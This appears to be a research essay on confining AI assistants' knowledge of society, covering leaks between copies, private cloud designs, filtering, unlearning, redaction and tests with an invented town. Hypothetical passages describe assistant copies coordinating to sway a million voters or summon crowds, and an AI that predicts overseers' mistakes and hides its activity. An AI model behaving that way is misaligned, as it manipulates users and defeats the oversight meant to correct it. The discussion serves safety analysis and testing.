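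Information can also pass between copies when one reads what another has written. Tom's assistant might post a summary of the residents' meeting on the association's website, and Maria's assistant might read it the next day. Neither assistant has seen the other user's files, but Maria's now has the details of the meeting that Tom's selected for the summary.

Assistants can also write to each other directly. Of the 58 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 18 concerned assistants that deal with other people, or with other people's agents, on their user's behalf. In one, a workplace assistant had to work out which colleagues had the information it needed and get it from them. Other studies found that assistants used material from a user's private mail and calendar in tasks involving other people, or disclosed more than the task required.

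A single round of such exchanges could already make a difference. In the ego network described earlier, each of Tom's 150 contacts knows 119 people whom Tom doesn't. Suppose that every contact has an assistant, and that each assistant tells Tom's how many of those 119 people oppose the data centre. If nobody appears on two lists, the reports cover 17,850 strangers. The correlation between friends is still 0.3, so two strangers who share a friend have a correlation of 0.3² = 0.09. Two strangers who are connected only through Tom are four steps apart and have a correlation of 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. The average over all pairs is about 0.0086, which gives an effective sample size of

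17,850 / (1 + 17,849 × 0.0086) ≈ 115.

The margin for Tom's assistant would shrink from 30 points to about 9. This is probably too optimistic, since friends of friends often know one another and live in the same places. Even on this estimate, the 17,850 people reached through Tom provide no more information than the circles of 11 unrelated users. A provider that sees users all over the country has a large advantage over assistants that exchange information only with their neighbours.

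### What private clouds rule out

Apple and Google have both built systems meant to stop the provider from seeing what users send to its servers. *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple enforces this and its promise to keep nothing once a request is finished. The user's device checks that the servers' software matches an entry in a public log, then encrypts each request so that only a small set of servers can read it. The servers have no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging, and only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

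In 2026 Apple began running some of its most demanding requests in Google's data centres, under the same five core requirements. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar design. Google discards the data when a session ends, and its administrators have no access to it. But products that run on the system can collect statistics. Google processes the data inside protected hardware and receives only anonymous totals, which would be enough to show how common something is among users.

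If these systems work as their makers describe, they prevent later models from training on the requests and a common memory from building up on the servers. They do not prevent the device from sharing statistics or control what happens after an assistant uses an outside tool. Google promises that no user data leaves its protected environment without the user's explicit intent or action, but asking an assistant to book a restaurant is such an action.

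### Copies that act alike without communicating

Even if every route between the copies were closed, they would still have the same weights, so they would usually give similar answers in similar contexts. One copy can therefore predict fairly well what the others will do by considering what it would do itself.

A copy can also treat its user as one draw from all the people who might be writing to it. Suppose someone asks how many painkillers it takes to cause liver damage. The sender might be a worried parent, a nursing student, a novelist or a person in danger, and the assistant usually can't check. It can compare possible replies by their expected value over everyone who might send that message:

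value of a reply = Σ P(kind of person | message) × value of the reply for that kind of person.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recommends that Claude imagine the full range of people who could plausibly send a message in a given context, and consider which way of responding would be best overall. This exercise has a sensible purpose, which is to decide when to help and when to be careful, but it involves reasoning about a population within a single conversation. The probabilities come mainly from training, and the user's data may contribute only the message itself, so no rule about data access can prevent this reasoning.

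Copies of an assistant with a harmful aim could use the same reasoning. Suppose that a million undecided voters each have a copy of the same assistant, and that all the copies prefer the same candidate. Each copy can word its answers in the way that is likely to win over the most voters like its user. Together the copies then run a single campaign, without any of them needing to know anything about another copy's user.

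Copies can even aim for a total. If 10,000 copies aim for about 500 people in the town square, each can invite its user with a probability of 1 in 20, and the number of invitations will almost always fall between 450 and 550. Every copy has to estimate roughly how many copies there are, predict that the others will follow the same rule, and choose the same time and place, such as noon on Saturday. The copies also have to estimate how many people will accept. If only a tenth do, about 50 people will turn up, and no copy will find out in time to invite more.

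This is all consistent with premise 4, because the copies have not pooled any data. But premise 4 protects less than it seems to, since shared training can partly substitute for communication. However, the copies can't correct a mistake they all share. If the model wrongly predicts that pensioners care most about parking, every copy will make the same unsuccessful appeal to its pensioner, and each will have data on only one failure.

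### What confinement withholds

When confinement does hold, the assistant lacks several things that training can't replace, including an accurate, current count of people's opinions, as the pooled circles show.

Pooled copies can also combine address books into a joint map of who knows whom. If 1,000 of the town's 20,000 residents are users, their address books directly show about a tenth of the friendships in town, those in which at least one friend is a user. If half the residents are users, the share is three quarters. Pooled copies can also predict friendships between non-users by the method of Horvát and colleagues, which needs more than one user's address book.

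Confinement also prevents experiments across users. Tom's assistant could try two wordings of an appeal on his contacts, with 75 people in each group. Even if the contacts didn't discuss it among themselves, the margin of error for the difference would be about 16 points, too large to detect a two-point effect. With 100,000 users split randomly into two groups, the margin would be 0.6 points, and the copies could discover which wording works instead of relying on the model's forecast. They could then check whether the effect differs between subgroups of users. In a subgroup of 10,000, the margin would be about 2 points, small enough to detect the larger differences.

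Finally, confined copies can't take part in coordinated action that adapts to events, because copies that merely think alike have to settle everything in advance. Pooled copies could see that only 50 people had accepted, work out which other users had friends among those 50, and approach them next. They could also give different users different tasks, and change the plan when the police closed the square.

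A provider that stores its users' conversations and contacts can still count opinions, link address books and compare two versions of an answer on random groups of users, whatever each assistant can see. Models may have access to this knowledge as well as staff. In Clio, for example, language models read and summarise conversations so that people don't have to. Other models at a company can therefore process conversations from a million accounts even though the copy that talks to Tom sees only his data.

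## Keeping a model of society out, and testing whether it worked

Confinement can stop copies of an assistant from pooling current facts, but each copy still has whatever it learned about people in training. A developer who wants an assistant with no model of society has to change the training, the finished model or the files it reads. Some AI safety researchers have argued for going further and building AI that does not model people at all.

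### The case for AI without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant made this case in 2019 in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their main concern is how people check an AI's work. In their example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city and its developers inspect the plan. If the AI knows nothing about people, it can't work out what would impress the developers, so a plan that looks good probably is good. An AI that models people may instead have found a plan suited to winning their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject, so that a high score doesn't show much about how well they know the subject. A weaker form of the problem remains even without human models, because developers who reject visibly bad designs and try again will gradually favour systems whose faults they can't see.

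Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug might reverse the sign of an AI's goal, making it pursue the opposite of what its developers intended. That would probably do less harm if the goal concerned abstract puzzles than if it concerned human preferences. An AI with a good psychological model could also predict which mistakes its overseers will make and hide its activity from them. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". They don't consider these arguments decisive, and mainly want more research on systems that don't use such models.

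### Usefulness and oversight

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that such systems would be much less useful. Shah measured knowledge of what people want in bits, each of which halves the number of behaviours an AI might adopt. Picking the right reply out of a million takes about 20 bits. Shah argued that the most useful AI is the one that takes in the most bits, but that an AI with a great many of them has a model of people, even if nobody meant to build one. Shah also doubted that developers would limit themselves to such systems while competitors built more useful ones.

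Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded that useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to people, and that even a puzzle contains information about its designer.

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question in 2021 and agreed that it is a matter of degree. Shah thought that how much an AI has to model people depends largely on its task, with physics requiring very little and marketing a great deal. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does valuable science with hardly any knowledge of people. Garrabrant hoped that similar systems might develop technology, such as reliable brain scanning, that makes the later problems easier, but he gave this only a modest chance of working. Choosing tasks that require little knowledge of people doesn't help with an email assistant, whose job includes judging whether Maria will take offence at a reply.

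The other main objection is that oversight teaches an AI about people. If overseers judge only results, such as whether a predicted protein shape is correct, their feedback contains little information about them. If they also judge how the AI reached its results, which may be the best way to catch bad reasoning early, their feedback shows what they notice and approve of. Shah guessed that judging the reasoning too might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a number Shah stressed was invented, and a marketing system about one percent more.

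Garrabrant answered that overseers need a line they can enforce. With decades of effort, they might learn to tell an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but Garrabrant saw no hope of telling honest help from manipulation once both involve thinking about people. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and pointed out that a sufficiently capable physics system with its own goals would have reason to start learning about people anyway. They did not settle which approach is riskier.

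### Filtering text about people

A developer can try to keep a subject out of a model by removing text about it before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about this biology that they had to answer without comparing options. Their general knowledge did not measurably suffer, and they were substantially resistant to relearning the subject from about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

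*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one 30th. Both methods worked better on larger models, and performance on other subjects fell only slightly, mostly in biology.

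*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out discussion of AI and stories about menacing non-human intelligences, and its word list alone flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. A filter for text about people would have to remove far more, because people appear in most news, fiction, history, correspondence and online discussion. A model trained on the remainder might be good at algebra, but it couldn't write a letter of condolence or recognize that "fine, do what you like" may be a complaint.

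A narrower filter could remove opinion polls, census tables and sociology papers with little loss. It would stop a model from repeating published results, but not from learning the same patterns from ordinary sentences. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, that don't depend on precise knowledge. Much of a model of society is likewise spread across many documents. Reports of persuasion experiments might be a better target, because their findings are precise and appear in relatively few documents. But current models can forecast the results of experiments published after their training, so deleting old reports would probably remove only part of this forecasting skill.

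A filtered model can also still use whatever it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about the filtered material well when a passage containing the answer was in the context. Tom's assistant could do the same if the residents' association emailed him its survey. Without the survey, it would still have his contacts. If a perfect filter removed the assistant's prior, its error in estimating the share of opponents in the town would rise from 8.4 points to 15.5, which is slightly less than double.

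### Piecing together what the filter removed

A model may also work out facts that no document in its training states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, further trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and each hidden place had about 5,000 examples. No example named the place, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about the country and its food. The model already knew where the other cities were, and a few distances are enough to fix a point on a map.

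Another of their experiments is closer to inferring a model of society. They trained models on individual coin flips, one at a time, and the models could then report whether a coin was biased. Each homeowner who gives an opinion on new building is like one flip of a biased coin. Deleting a poll removes the stated percentage but leaves the individual opinions in place.

The ability was unreliable in the models of 2024. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex patterns. The training examples were also far more orderly than ordinary text, where people lie, joke and repeat each other. Later research has found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained only to make risky choices and then called themselves risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that explain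 new examples using facts from earlier training. Since the larger model did better in 2024, today's models can probably recover more from scattered hints, but nobody has measured this for a model trained without polls.

Treutlein and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the hints in its context, and it mostly failed to connect them. They did not let it reason step by step, as current assistants routinely do, so the result is weak evidence of what an assistant could deduce from a mailbox today.

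### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further. A common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to text on the unwanted subject and leaves its response to other text unchanged. This takes far less computation than training a new model, but the knowledge is easy to restore. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford tested, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much retraining with their strictest token filter as with RMU.

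Knowledge can even return by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that another method, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation based on networks that learn logical clauses. Erasing a clause often moves the weights only slightly, so unrelated training may push them back.

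Filtered models can relearn quickly too, at least by one measure. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. When the developers had also trained the model against medical text during pretraining, it needed 2.1 million. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but that study tested whether models could answer expert questions, and a model can probably pick up the style of medical prose well before it learns much medicine. Still, ten years of mail can easily exceed 100,000 tokens, which is about the length of a short novel. An assistant that trained continually on its user's files, as Gwern proposes, might soon recover much of its ability to predict what people write.

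Facts about society are also hard to remove one at a time, because a model can infer them from each other. Suppose unlearning removes the fact that pensioners tend to oppose new building, but leaves the facts that pensioners tend to own their homes and that homeowners tend to oppose new building. The model can still infer the removed fact from the other two. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls for "deep unlearning", which also removes the supporting facts that would allow this. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests for such leaks with several standard forms of logical inference. With public opinion, there may be no good point at which to stop removing facts, since nearly every fact about a group supports inferences about many others.

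Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also prevented O'Brien and colleagues' models from using forbidden information placed in the context, although further training could undo this. Developers want this protection for weapons biology, but an assistant that could no longer use information about people in its context would be unable to read its user's mail.

### Redaction and differential privacy

Developers can also use redaction software to replace the names of non-users before the assistant reads a message, or to delete everything non-users wrote. Deleting their words would protect Maria very well but leave Tom's assistant with half of every conversation. Replacing names removes less information and has some effect. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, assistants revealed fewer secrets when the same person appeared under a different label in each clause. However, Tom needs his assistant to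 know which messages are Maria's, and the assistant may recognise her from her shifts and her choir practice anyway. A compromise would let it read Maria's message to draft a reply but forbid it to save notes about her.

Like the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to training data, redaction is much better at removing specific details than at hiding general patterns. *HumanLLM* (2026), a project to simulate human behaviour, had a language model replace home addresses, ID numbers and other private details with fictitious ones. The cleaned collection of 2.8 million Reddit posts, 1.7 million reviews and about a million tweets and blogs could still be used to train a simulator of people.

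Differential privacy has the same limitation by design. Its guarantee is that any result is almost equally likely with or without one person's record:

P(result | data with Maria) ≤ e^ε × P(result | data without Maria),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A small ε means strong protection. To publish how many of the town's 20,000 residents oppose the data centre with ε = 1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. An observer learns almost nothing about Maria from the published number, but can easily tell whether 8,000 or 12,000 residents are opposed.

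Hiding that difference would take much more noise. The two totals are 4,000 people apart, so ε would have to be about 1/4,000 to protect the total as well as ε = 1 protects Maria. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 5,700 people, more than a quarter of the town, and the count would be nearly useless. A developer who wants to hide facts about the population therefore needs a different tool. Differential privacy during pretraining could stop a model from memorising Maria's phone number, but the model could still learn how nurses vote.

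### Weaker models and tighter permissions

A smaller model is likely to contain less information about society and to be worse at reconstructing information it was never given. In the comparison with the Pew survey, the smallest open model's stated percentages were no more accurate than a uniform guess. But such a model also writes worse emails and misinterprets more requests.

*Digital Metabolism* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this trade-off by removing facts from a model while keeping its ability to reason. It argues that erasing facts does little damage to reasoning if the weight changes that erase them are almost perpendicular to those that affect logic. Facts such as birthplaces and capital cities may be roughly separable in this way, but social understanding doesn't divide as cleanly into facts and logic. For example, knowing that a colleague who copies in the manager is probably annoyed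 is part of a model of how people respond, but it is neither a fact about a named person nor a rule of logic.

Narrow systems such as AlphaFold avoid the problem only because their tasks don't involve dealing with people. A company could use them for more scientific and engineering work and reserve broad assistants for jobs that involve other people. Fewer systems would then have a model of society, but the assistants that read mail would still have one.

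Another option is to limit what an assistant may do rather than what it knows. It could be required to get the user's approval for every message, limit the number of recipients, and refuse to tailor political appeals to particular groups. An inspector can check whether the assistant followed these rules by reading a log of its messages, which is much easier than proving that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. The main drawback is inconvenience, though Tom may also soon approve everything without reading it.

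O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A provider could filter sensitive knowledge out of a model and keep it in a database that only trusted users' assistants can search. Detailed opinion data could be stored this way, available to a public health agency but not to an email assistant. This would restrict access to the newest and most exact figures, but the model could still make rough estimates from its training.

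Limits on an assistant's actions can't stop it from persuading its own user, because conversation is the service it provides. A cap on messages also wouldn't stop 10,000 copies from each sending one invitation to the town square. An overseer could only notice this by comparing conversations across accounts, as Anthropic did when it used Clio to find a network of spam accounts. A provider that collects no statistics at all, to satisfy the strictest form of confinement, could not make that comparison, so confinement can hide coordinated behaviour from the people who would want to stop it.

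### Separating the prior from the user's data

To find out which measures work, a tester has to separate what a model learned in training from what it learned from the user. That requires four conditions:

| | No user data | One user's data |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | The baseline guess | What one person's files teach on their own |
| Prior | What training supplies | What the finished assistant knows |

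The tester scores each of the five kinds of knowledge separately, because how the two sources combine depends on the kind. For the share of residents who oppose the data centre, the two sources' contributions add up. In the earlier example, the prior was worth 25 survey respondents and Tom's circle about 10, so the four conditions are worth 0, 10, 25 and 35 respondents.

Maria's job shows a different pattern. A random guess among four kinds of work gives nursing a probability of 25 percent. The prior alone gives it 5 percent, the share of local workers who are nurses. Her messages alone leave it at 25 percent, because a reader who doesn't know who uses the phrase "on lates" can't learn anything about her job from it. The prior and the messages together raise it to 70 percent. A tester who examined only one source at a time would wrongly conclude that her job couldn't be inferred.

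If confinement keeps a model of society out of the finished assistant, the assistant should score no better than the baseline. To support the weaker claim that the user's data adds little, the assistant only needs to score about the same as the prior alone.

The condition with one person's data and no prior is the hardest to create, because a model has to learn language from somewhere. The nearest real case is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They trained a neural network only on recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings included 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of his waking life, and 37,500 transcribed remarks. The network learned to match video frames with what people were saying at the time.

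Vong and colleagues then gave the child's network a word and four pictures to choose from. Chance would give 25 percent. With scenes from the child's own surroundings, the network was right 61.6 percent of the time, close to the 66.7 percent scored by CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. With photographs of unfamiliar objects on white backgrounds, the network scored only 34.7 percent, while CLIP scored 99.4 percent. The network also confused "hand" with sand, because people around this child mostly mentioned hands when he was playing in sand.

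Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work with three children. Networks trained on one child's recordings did better than chance in another child's surroundings, but worse than in the surroundings they had learned from. More recordings of the same child helped little: with 3.5 times as much data as the original network had, accuracy was 63.2 percent instead of 61.6. This resembles the limit on what extra contacts from one circle can add, although the test pictures may have been too ambiguous for a much higher score.

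These studies show that a network can learn something general from one person's data alone, so a tester can't assume that this condition will score zero. They don't show whether a system could learn the make-up of a population from one person's life, because they tested names for visible things. Balls look much the same in most homes, but opinions and friendships differ between social circles. Vong and colleagues also stated that beliefs and intentions were outside the scope of their study.

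### A test with an invented society

Nobody can remove the prior from a capable assistant, so a tester could make the prior wrong instead. The design suggested below does not come from any published study.

A program creates a town of 20,000 residents whose statistics differ sharply from those of real towns. Pensioners welcome the data centre, a promise of lower bills reduces support for it, and most people befriend those who disagree with them. Ordinary code assigns the residents' traits and friendships, and a language model then writes their messages and calendars to match. The tester must check this writing because the language model may reintroduce real-world associations. The assistant receives one resident's files and answers questions about the whole town.

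A short handbook with the town's true statistics can supply the missing prior. The tester can then compare the assistant's answers when it has the files, the handbook, both, or neither. These answers also show how much the assistant relies on its knowledge of the real world. For example, if 40 percent of real people and 70 percent of the invented residents hold an opinion, an estimate of 46 percent is 80 percent of the way from the correct figure to the real-world one.

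For comparison, the tester should calculate what a simple statistical method could infer from the same resident's contacts. A single trial would prove little, since estimates from one resident's contacts typically miss by about 15 points. Averaging over 100 residents, each from a separately generated town, would reduce that uncertainty to about 1.6 points.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) is the closest precedent. It builds matching collections of documents about the real world and an invented one to separate what a model remembers from what it can work out. A performance gap between the two worlds remained even when models could look up the relevant pages. The invented town would apply the same idea to populations, where the assistant sees only a small, unrepresentative part of what it has to describe.

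A tester could also use the town to detect leaks between copies of the assistant, by giving each of 1,000 copies a different resident's files and asking it about the whole town. Isolated copies should disagree widely, with many of them wrong by 15 points or more. If they all came within a point or two of the truth, they would almost certainly be sharing data. The tester could also ask the provider's next model the same questions several months later. The town exists nowhere else, so accurate answers about its oddest features would be strong evidence that the provider had trained on the files.

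A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because an assistant may know more than its answers reveal. Testers should therefore ask in several ways, such as by having it state percentages, bet on which of two residents holds an opinion, or choose which message to send. Testers also can't use the invented town to measure how much an assistant knows about real people, so they still need surveys and experiments whose results appeared after the model's training ended.
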